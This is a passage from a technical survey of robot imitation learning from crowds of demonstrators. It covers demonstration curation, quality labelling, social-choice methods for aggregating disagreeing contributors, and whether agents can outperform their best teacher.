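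The calculation takes about as much computing time as training the policy. It also treats each demonstration separately, even though it may be safe to remove either of two similar demonstrations but not both. Newer work tries to reduce the computation or the need for rollouts. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures influence on a set of target demonstrations instead of rollouts. Its method beat methods based on similar states and actions by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts influence scores to the fine-tuning of π0, a large robot model, and *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) proposes scoring demonstrations before any training on them.

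Scores based on movement alone are even easier to compute. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports 16% higher success on the transport task from keeping only the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations, and *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found a similar benefit from ranking movements by their frequencies. Like COBALT's path-length filter, these scores measure only the movement itself, and a smooth movement can still be the wrong one. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores based only on actions miss the structural defects that harm policies most.

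### Keeping everything and labelling its quality

A compromise is to label each recording by quality, train on all of them, and request good behaviour when the robot runs. Suppose 30 of 100 drivers turn too late at a post, and the labels are right 90% of the time. The "good" label then covers 63 timely turns and 3 late ones. When asked for good behaviour, a policy that has learned the difference turns late 4.5% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary cloning.

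Removing the recordings labelled "bad" would also give 4.5% in this case. But keeping them helps the network learn to recognise objects and predict movements, and they may be the only recordings of some situations.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied this idea to a large robot model at the company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, labels short stretches of behaviour instead of whole recordings. A second network predicts the value $V$ of each situation, which is minus the number of steps still needed to finish the task. Failed attempts get a large negative value. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the network had predicted:

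$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and the reward $r_k$ is −1 for each step before the end. Suppose the prediction is 40 more steps. If the prediction ten steps later is 20, the advantage is $-10 - 20 + 40 = +10$. If it has risen to 45, the advantage is −15. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". When the robot runs, its instructions include the positive label.

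It is also possible to exaggerate the difference between good and ordinary behaviour:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the policy's behaviour under the positive label. With $\beta = 2$, the share of late turns in the example falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. Amin and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 1$ and adjusted the threshold instead, because a high $\beta$ can push the robot into extreme movements.

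RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The robot also practised and received corrections from people, so most of this improvement is not evidence about labelling. A closer comparison, on folding T-shirts and shorts, used the same practice data but gave low-advantage actions less weight instead of labelling them. That policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. Even in this comparison, the two policies started from differently trained models, so labelling was not the only difference.

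The cleanest test comes from a later model, *π0.7*. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each recording with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the stretches that contain mistakes. Training sometimes omits the labels so that the model also works without them. When the robot runs, its instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of the recordings match.

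Ai and colleagues ranked the human recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed. They then trained eight models from scratch, on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and all of the data, each with and without the labels. Adding weaker data kept improving the model when it had the labels, but could make it worse when it didn't. They give the results only in a chart and trained one model per setting, but the contrast supports both the claim that weak recordings can harm an ordinary clone and the claim that they still contain something worth learning.

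Speed may account for part of the benefit. In a related test on laundry, espresso and box building, removing the labels lowered the number of successes per hour more clearly than the success rate. A policy cloned from both slow and fast operators will often be slow, and labelling demonstrations by length directly addresses this.

Labels help only if they capture the difference that matters. In Chen and colleagues' test, the policy with success and failure labels reached 87.1%, below Demo-SCORE's 94.4%. Every human and scripted demonstration had succeeded, so the hard-to-copy methods had the same "success" label as the reliable ones. More detailed labels seem to do better. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), a policy sorts its own rollouts into four levels of quality, learns from them and always aims for the highest. This improved quality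 and success together more than cloning only the best 10% of successful rollouts did.

### When removal helps and when it hurts

Removing demonstrations can help or hurt on the same task. On the square nut, Chen and colleagues gained almost 15 points by removing demonstrations, while Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. This is probably because their data differed. Chen and colleagues had up to 600 demonstrations, including some from scripted controllers whose methods the policy could not copy well. Agia and colleagues started with about 200 recordings by people of mixed skill. In the 2021 study, randomly halving that crowd's data had already cut success on this task from 78.0% to 60.7%.

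On the simplest task, lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result, so removing demonstrations did no harm but gained little. On the transport task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations did better than one trained on the full set in earlier work. Removing demonstrations at random badly hurts performance on this task, so well-chosen removals can help even when data is scarce. Agia and colleagues suggest that weak demonstrations do the most harm on tasks that need precision.

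Choosing demonstrations carefully still matters with a large pretrained model. When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on their real-robot data, it also performed better with the curated demonstrations, even though these had been chosen for a much smaller policy. Pretraining makes it easier to be selective, because a pretrained model can match a single-task model with three to five times less data for that task, according to *Physical AI*.

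There is less reason to remove data during pretraining. Chen and colleagues recommend their method only for the final stage of training, because it narrows the range of states the policy has seen. Ai and colleagues found that leaving out the most varied 20% of their data lowered success on new tasks much more than leaving out a random 20%. RoboCrowd's café recordings were also more often useful as a first stage of training than mixed in with expert recordings. Amin and colleagues similarly label all their data for pretraining, then fine-tune on demonstrations of the target task, all marked as positive.

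Skilled operators seldom drop the shirt, so most recordings of picking it up again come from weaker operators. Removing the weaker operators' recordings raises the average quality of the data but leaves the robot with few or no examples of how to recover when it drops the shirt itself. This loss is the hardest to notice, because a test that starts from tidy positions may not reveal it.

Working with parts of recordings reduces this risk. Demo-SCORE did almost as well when it removed short segments instead of whole demonstrations (93.4%, compared with 94.4%). *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) describes a method that cuts the poor segments out of recordings by five non-experts. The result depends on how much it cuts, and on the nut task, cutting more or less than the best setting lowered success. The method does not yet treat recoveries separately, but they appear in its scores as a sharp rise in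 deviation followed by a return to normal, and the paper proposes using this pattern to keep them. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses retries as a training signal and gives less weight to the mistake itself. RECAP's labels can also separate a mistake from the recovery. If the shirt is on the floor with 60 steps to go, and ten steps later only 35 remain, the advantage is +15, even if the rest of the recording was clumsy.

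*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) offers another way to learn from weak recordings without copying them in full. The method trains a diffusion policy on them at only some of the denoising stages.

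## Whether disagreement among contributors is error

Judging which demonstrations are better requires a standard. ILEED and LEOS-IL use a single best policy as that standard, so disagreement counts as error. Other researchers think contributors may want different things, in which case combining their behaviour is a collective choice, like an election.

Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when contributors share a goal and the task has a clear outcome. Drivers who all want to get past a post disagree mainly because some of them misjudge the gap. Even on questions of taste or values, an answer may not express a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets of people's judgements of AI systems. Removing the people whose answers were least consistent changed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6%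 of prompts. A method that treats every answer as a preference would give those people's answers full weight.

The case for treating disagreement as a problem of collective choice is that a learning method favours some contributors' preferences over others', even when its designers think of disagreement as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain this for the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to learn a reward from comparisons. The model gives each option a score, and the further one option's score is above another's, the more likely people are to prefer it. With unlimited data and a separate score for each option, the scores rank the options exactly as the Borda count does, an 18th-century voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

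Suppose 60 drivers rank three routes A-B-C and 40 rank them B-C-A. Sixty of the 100 drivers prefer A to either alternative, but under the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. The model therefore gives B the highest reward, although A would have had the highest reward if nobody had suggested C. There may be good reasons to prefer the Borda count, since it favours widely acceptable options, but choosing it is a decision about whose preferences prevail when contributors disagree.

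### Three drivers and no winner

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose driver 1 ranks three routes A-B-C, driver 2 ranks them B-C-A and driver 3 ranks them C-A-B. Drivers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, drivers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and drivers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever route the agent takes, two of the three drivers would prefer the same other route. The Borda count doesn't break the tie, because it gives each route three points.

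A skill model would still rate one driver as an expert. Take a model in which one ranking is correct and each driver answers each comparison correctly with a fixed probability of at least one half. If A-B-C is correct, driver 1 is right on all three comparisons and the other two drivers are right on one each. The model fits best when driver 1 is always right and the other two guess at random, which gives the nine answers a probability of 1/64. This is 7.6 times the highest probability possible if all three drivers must be equally skilled.

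But the model fits just as well with driver 2 or driver 3 as the expert, so its starting guess determines which one it reports. More data of the same kind makes this problem worse. If the drivers gave the same answers ten times over, the model would favour unequal skill by about 600 million to one, but the three drivers would still be tied for expert.

One response is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that, on average, no majority prefers an alternative to the lottery. In the cycle, it gives each route a probability of one third. The agent should draw once per trip, because changing routes halfway may please nobody. A model that can represent several methods could also keep all three routes, weighted by each driver's number of recordings.

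*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses a different rule for random choice, in which each of $N$ people controls $1/N$ of the probability and puts it on their favourite options. This rule also gives each route in the cycle a probability of one third. But if two of three drivers prefer A to B, the maximal lottery always picks A, while this rule picks B a third of the time.

### Teachers who share an aim

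Between a crowd with one goal and a crowd with conflicting goals lies a crowd whose goals differ slightly. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that all the teachers' rewards are noisy versions of a shared one. Teacher $i$'s reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r_i(s,a) = w_i \cdot \phi(s,a), \qquad w_i = w^* + \eta_i$$

Here $\phi$ lists features such as speed and smoothness, $w^*$ contains the shared weights on those features, and $\eta_i$ is random noise. Each teacher acts optimally under their own weights, while the agent tries to do well under the shared ones. Noothigattu and colleagues motivate this model by citing the philosopher John Rawls's suggestion that people have common moral rules but follow them imperfectly.

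Some methods of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a reward from someone's behaviour, average the features over all the recordings and look for a policy with the same averages. Because the reward is linear in the features, this policy earns about as much as picking a teacher at random for each trip and following that teacher throughout. With enough recordings, pooling can therefore match the average teacher.

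The average teacher may do noticeably worse than the best policy. Suppose a fast road has features (2, −1), a gentle road has (−1, 2) and a middle road has (1, 1). If the shared weights are (1, 1), the middle road has a reward of 2 and the others have a reward of 1. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each weight, only about 35% of teachers take the middle road, so a random teacher's expected reward is about 1.35. Recruiting more teachers does not close the gap, because they divide between the roads in the same proportions. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the expected gap grows at most linearly with the number of features, and gave an example in which it grows linearly.

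They also proved that no method can always do better than the average teacher. They constructed a choice between three options with two possible sets of shared weights. The best option differs between the two sets, but under either set exactly a third of the teachers choose each option. Even an agent that knew the policies of infinitely many teachers could not tell which option was best.

The three roads are an easier case. Roughly equal numbers of teachers take the fast and gentle roads, which suggests that the shared weights are balanced and that the middle road is best, however few people use it. Noothigattu and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that finds the weights that best explain the split among teachers. In simulations with 500 teachers, it identified the best of three options every time across a wide range of settings, including some in which that option was the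 least popular. The algorithm handles only single decisions and requires known features and normally distributed noise.

It also depends on the teachers wanting the same thing. If half the crowd wants speed and half wants a gentle ride, the same calculation still gives a policy between the two, but that policy is a compromise between two groups rather than what everyone was trying to do.

### Voting on whole policies

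A simple way to choose for people with different aims is to add up their rewards and maximise the total. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object that the result depends on the scale of each person's reward. Suppose the three drivers in the cycle assign 2 to their favourite route, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Each route then has a total of 3. If driver 1's rewards were ten times larger, the totals would be 21, 12 and 3, and the agent would always take route A. Driver 1 would still drive exactly as before, so nobody could learn the right scale by watching the drivers.

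Alamdari and colleagues use ranks instead. A policy's rank for person $i$ is the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better:

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{\pi' : J_i(\pi') \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\mathrm{vol}\{\text{all policies}\}}$$

Here $J_i$ is the person's expected reward. To measure volume, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a shape with flat sides.

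In the cycle, taking each route a third of the time has a rank of 50% for every driver. No policy has a higher rank for all three, because their expected rewards always add up to 3, so at least one driver gets 1 or less. Alamdari and colleagues' *max-quantile* rule, which makes the lowest rank as high as possible, would therefore choose this equal split. They proved that some policy has a rank of at least $1/e$, about 37%, for everyone, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree.

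Other voting rules also apply to policies. The Borda count adds up the ranks, and approval voting counts the people who rank a policy above some threshold, such as 90%. Under a veto rule, 40% of the people can together rule out 40% of the policies. Some rules are hard to compute. For example, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come close to maximising the number of people who get their ideal policy.

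They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Warehouses left alone become risky and then have incidents, and each person cares about only some of them. The table gives averages over ten simulated settings, with each person's reward rescaled to run from 0 (the worst possible policy) to 1 (the best). A lower Gini index means a more equal result, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rewards.

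| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rules based on ranks gave much more equal results, especially with five people who each cared about a different warehouse. But people's penalties in the test were on very different scales, while the results were measured on a common scale, which puts the rules that use raw rewards at a disadvantage. Alamdari and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of rescaling the rewards before adding them up.

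The method also requires a full model of the environment and would need better algorithms to scale beyond thousands of people, states or actions. People may gain by misrepresenting their preferences, although this is harder when the agent infers preferences from how they act.

Ranks do not determine which rule is fair. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of averages that ranges from the ordinary mean to the reward of the worst-off person, so somebody has to decide how much extra weight the worst-off should get. Sometimes the fairest rule depends on whether the agent may choose at random. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) studies language models that write a statement on behalf of a divided group. It judges a single statement by how well it serves the worst-off member, but uses a different standard for a random choice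 among statements.

Even people with identical rewards can need a compromise. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), two people receive the same reward at every step but differ in how much they value the future. The policy that maximizes their combined welfare is one that neither would choose alone, and the agent may have to remember its past to follow it.

### Crowd-PrefRL

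Contributors can also compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) ask every member of a crowd to watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and pick the better clip in each pair. The method combines their answers into one label per pair, learns a reward from the labels and trains the robot to maximise it. The next clips show the robot's new behaviour.

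To combine the answers, the method estimates how reliable each person is from how often people agree. Suppose both clips are equally likely to be better and people make mistakes independently. If person $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and answers count as +1 or −1, the covariance between two people's answers is

$$C_{ij} = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

For example, suppose three people are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The first two agree on 74% of the pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The covariances are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the last gives $0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$. The square root is 0.8, so the first person must be right 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers.

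For larger crowds, the method uses the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, whose entries $v_i$, one per person, rank people by reliability. The method labels each pair with the sign of the weighted vote $\sum_i v_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is person $i$'s answer.

Chhan and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 6 percentage points. The advantage was larger when people differed more in reliability.

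They then trained robots with two crowds of 11. In one crowd, the weighted vote was about 3 points more accurate, and its robots earned more reward on all three walking and running tasks. On two tasks, they came close to robots trained with perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two votes were about equally accurate and the robots differed less. The robots' results are averages over ten training runs, excluding the best two and the worst two. No real people took part. Because everyone has to judge every pair, a crowd of 11 people would have to give 11,000 answers to label 1,000 pairs.

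To test whether the method could detect a minority, Chhan and colleagues simulated nine people who judged by the true reward with some errors, three who answered at random and three who wanted the opposite. The weights $v_i$ formed three separate groups. In theory, the weights should be near zero for the people who answered at random and negative for those who wanted the opposite, so the weighted vote reverses the latter's answers.

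A minority view is easiest to find when it is the exact opposite of the majority's. Suppose instead that three people agree with the majority on 70% of pairs and consistently want something else on the other 30%. Their individual weights would look like those of people who share the majority's goal but make mistakes 30% of the time. Comparing the three with one another would reveal the difference, because they would always agree, whereas people making independent mistakes at that rate would agree only 58% of the time.

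A negative weight also doesn't show why someone disagrees, since a saboteur and an honest person with the opposite aim would both get one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make a strong case for reversing negatively weighted answers when they come from saboteurs. Their method learns a trust value for each person, which can be negative, and doesn't require people to judge the same pairs. On four simulated robot tasks, it produced better policies than three earlier methods when some people systematically gave wrong answers.

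But reversing the reward and every trust value fits the data equally well, so the method needs most contributors to be reliable to tell which version is right. Chhan and colleagues similarly assume that at least 51% of people share one goal. If eight of 15 people changed sides, the two groups would swap roles, even though nobody's skill had changed.

### Telling error from difference

Task success can settle the question when everyone defines success the same way. A driver who hits the post has made a mistake whatever route they prefer. Success is less useful when several behaviours work. All three drivers in the cycle may reach their destination, and adding a measure such as travel time to choose between them would favour the people who care most about it.

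Asking the same person again separates random mistakes from lasting differences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different people disagree, $D_{\text{diff}}$, with how often one person gives two different answers to the same question, $D_{\text{same}}$. They proved that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the amount of persistent disagreement, from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all answers favour passing the post on the left. If everyone chooses at random each time, both rates are 50% and $\tau$ is 0. If half the people always say left and half always say right, different people still disagree 50% of the time but nobody changes their answer, so $\tau$ is 1. One anonymous answer per person would look the same in both cases.

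People without a preference can produce the same 50/50 split if they have to choose, so Saravanan and colleagues let them decline to answer. They suggest asking more questions when many people decline, tailoring the agent to different people when persistent disagreement is high, and averaging when both are low. Their simulations used 512 ordinary answers per question and up to 64 repeated ones, far more than most robot projects could collect. The formula also assumes that repeated answers are independent, so someone who remembers their first answer will seem to have a firmer view than they do.

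A contributor can be consistently wrong, like a beginner who always turns too late. Ghafouri and colleagues note a similar problem when people interpret a question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently while judging different things. The remedy is a clearer question, since tailoring the agent to each person would preserve the misunderstanding.

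Clustering can identify groups of people who agree with one another more than their individual reliability predicts. It could also show that a crowd has no single ranking. Any two drivers in the cycle agree on only one comparison in three. If each comparison had one right answer and errors were independent, at least two of any three people would both be right at least half the time or both be wrong at least half the time, so those two would agree on at least half of the comparisons. Three comparisons are too few to rule out chance, but the same pattern over hundreds would be strong evidence against a skill model. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a separate reward for each cluster, so that the agent can follow the one that suits its user. However, beginners who learned the same bad habit would also form a cluster.

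Asking contributors can help where their behaviour is ambiguous. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate the reliability of several trainers while the agent learns, and ask for feedback on the actions the agent is least sure about. In preliminary tests, this sped up learning on most tasks. They ask which actions are good, but a project could also ask contributors what they were trying to do. Asking the drivers who passed the post on the right whether they meant to, and why, would separate those who misjudged the gap from those who wanted to see the far side, as long as they answered honestly.

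## Whether an agent can outdo its best contributor

When contributors share an aim and disagree only because they make mistakes, an agent may do better than any of them. It can cancel out their separate mistakes or learn from a ranking what makes some attempts better than others. It can also combine specialists by switching between them, which never does worse than following the best one throughout. If the agent practises with the task's true reward, its contributors' skill no longer limits it, and in Mirzaei and colleagues' tests a learner even gained from watching agents with weaker methods. By contrast, LEOS-IL, which takes its reward from the recordings, only roughly matched training on the contributors' optimal actions.

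Beating the best contributor usually means beating their average performance. Some experiments instead compare the agent with the best single recording, which is harder to beat because it may be partly the result of luck.

### Cancelling independent mistakes

Suppose five drivers each choose the correct side of a post 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

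$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

If 25 drivers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many drivers there are. If they make mistakes independently but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time, so voting makes a common bias worse.

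Small improvements in accuracy at each step matter most in long tasks. A policy that is right at 99% of steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, while one that is right at 99.9% of steps does so 90% of the time. If three contributors are each right at 99% of steps and err independently, a policy that follows their majority vote gets through all 100 steps 97% of the time. If they share a tenth of their mistakes, this falls to 88%.

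A cloned policy doesn't take this vote automatically, because it chooses each action as often as the crowd did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if the contributors contribute equally in every state, a policy that reproduces their average behaviour can't beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

The agent can follow the majority vote by lowering the *temperature* $\tau$ at which it picks actions. The usual method raises each action's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 98/2 at $\tau = 0.1$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the agent always takes the most common action. Zhang and colleagues proved that an agent with a low enough temperature outperforms the best contributor whenever the majority vote does. An agent that learns from only one contributor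 can also outperform that contributor if the contributor's mistakes are random.

### Chess players and their imitators

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's record, without being given the board, the ratings or the rules.

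At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both had ratings of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player at that level would score about 95% against someone rated 1000 and 76% against someone rated 1300. The comparison with people is indirect, because each model's rating comes from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Compared with a temperature of 1, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move in 100 games by the first model, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The uneven gains fit the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder at different moments.

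The third model did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think its data was not diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a careless 2000-rated one. The players' moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, the first two models also stopped at about 1500, so that rating may be the most a small network can reach without seeing the board. Comparing models trained on groups of players with equal skill but different variety in their moves would help distinguish the two explanations.

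### When most contributors are wrong

An agent can give the right answer even if most of its contributors are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts to write statements about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

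On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer, while the other 80 were scattered over many wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the same explanation for why voting can work in open-ended reasoning. Mistakes can't scatter like this when a driver chooses between left and right, because there is only one wrong answer.

Abreu and colleagues call this *denoising*. Their second mechanism, *selection*, works even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, as long as people write mostly about what they know. With enough experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. For demonstrations, the equivalent condition would be that people mostly record the tasks they are good at.

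The third mechanism, *generalisation*, produces answers that no contributor knows. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. A model that had learned nearly all the separate facts gave the right answer for 34% of such pairs, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's accuracy to over 60%. A similar ability could let an agent complete a route by joining stretches that different people had driven, but these tests involved only written facts.

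### Learning from a ranking

Voting can't fix a weakness that all the contributors share. If every driver is slow, an agent that follows the majority will be slow too. But if three drives took 60, 50 and 40 seconds, and someone ranks them in that order from worst to best, an agent could infer that faster is better and aim for 30 seconds, which nobody demonstrated.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed this idea into a method called T-REX. A network assigns a reward $r(s)$ to each state, and training adjusts it so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. The probability that demonstration $j$ is better than demonstration $i$ follows the Bradley–Terry model:

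$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{s \in j} r(s)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{s \in i} r(s)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_{s \in j} r(s)\right)}$$

If the totals are 3 and 2, this probability is 73%. The agent then practises to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, it learned from 12 demonstrations by an AI player at different stages of its training. When they ranked the demonstrations by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games. On Breakout, for example, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The exception was Hero, where it scored zero and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

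Many different rewards can fit the same ranking. If the faster drives also passed closer to the post, a reward for closeness would explain the ranking just as well, and an agent that maximised it would crash. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. On Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the agent happened to find a trick it could repeat for points. It scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration.

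T-REX can outdo its best demonstration even when the rankings contain some mistakes. Paid online workers ranked 63% to 88% of the pairs of demonstrations correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. When it learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best recording on three of five games.

Most of these demonstrations came from one steadily improving player, so they differed mainly in skill. A crowd's demonstrations also differ in method and aim, which makes it harder to tell which differences explain the ranking.

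### Beating what contributors find acceptable

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid the need for a ranking by using features for which lower is better, such as travel time and roughness. They start from the theory that people often settle for acceptable behaviour instead of looking for the best. The agent tries to beat every demonstration on every feature by a margin. Its shortfall, called *subdominance*, is

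$$\mathrm{subdom}(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \sum_k \max\left(0,\; \alpha_k\left(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\right) + 1\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's run, $\tilde\xi$ is the demonstration, $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$, and $1/\alpha_k$ is the margin. Suppose both margins are 1, a contributor took 40 seconds with a roughness of 6, and the agent takes 38 seconds with a roughness of 7. The time adds nothing to the shortfall, but the roughness adds 2. If the agent lowers its roughness to 5, the shortfall falls to zero. The contributor should then prefer the agent's run, no matter how they weigh time against roughness.

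The agent is trained to reduce its average shortfall against the demonstrations. Once it beats a poor demonstration by the margin on every feature, that demonstration no longer affects training, so the agent concentrates on the better ones without anyone labelling which those are.

The table compares average returns (total true reward) with two other methods. In this comparison, T-REX used the same features. The first five rows use 100 demonstrations per task from an imperfect trained agent, and the last uses demonstrations that people recorded with a game controller.

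| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | Focused satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 76 | 194 | 200 | 199 | 198 |
| Land a spacecraft | 112 | 284 | 256 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 968 | 4,293 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Land a spacecraft, human recordings | 173 | 303 | −254 | −310 | 193 |

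Focused satisficing beat the average demonstration every time, but beat the best one on only two tasks. GAIL, which is trained only to match the demonstrations, also beat the best one on those two tasks, so the new objective may not be why focused satisficing did.

Shah and colleagues also tested the methods on worse data by removing the best 10% to 40% of the demonstrations. Focused satisficing generally held up better than T-REX, except on HalfCheetah, where T-REX did exceptionally well. On the pole task, both methods still beat the best remaining demonstration.

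On the human recordings, focused satisficing was the only method with a positive return, but its return of 193 was just above the human average and far below the best human return. The four other versions of focused satisficing returned between −487 and 6, so the result depends heavily on the version. Shah and colleagues don't give each player's average, so it is unclear whether the agent beat the best player.

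Someone still has to choose the features and know that lower values of each are better. A varied crowd can also set an impossible standard. If one driver is very fast and another very smooth, the agent has to be faster than the first and smoother than the second. If no route allows both, it has to compromise.

### Contributors who make the same mistakes

T-REX needs a ranking, focused satisficing needs suitable features, and ordinary practice needs a reward, but all three can work with similar contributors. Voting needs contributors who make different mistakes, and combining specialists needs contributors with different strengths.

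A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ contributors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that it would have been right 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

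By a similar estimate, panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the one most human annotators gave. But the models were worth only 2.0 votes on another task that defined correctness differently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar contrast in forecasting, where the errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

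Larger crowds can't overcome this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each contributor's error as depending on a hidden score, part of which is common to everyone. If each contributor is right with probability $a$ and the scores have correlation $\rho$, the accuracy of an infinitely large majority is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For contributors who are right 60% of the time, this gives 79% when $\rho = 0.1$ and only 66% when $\rho = 0.4$.

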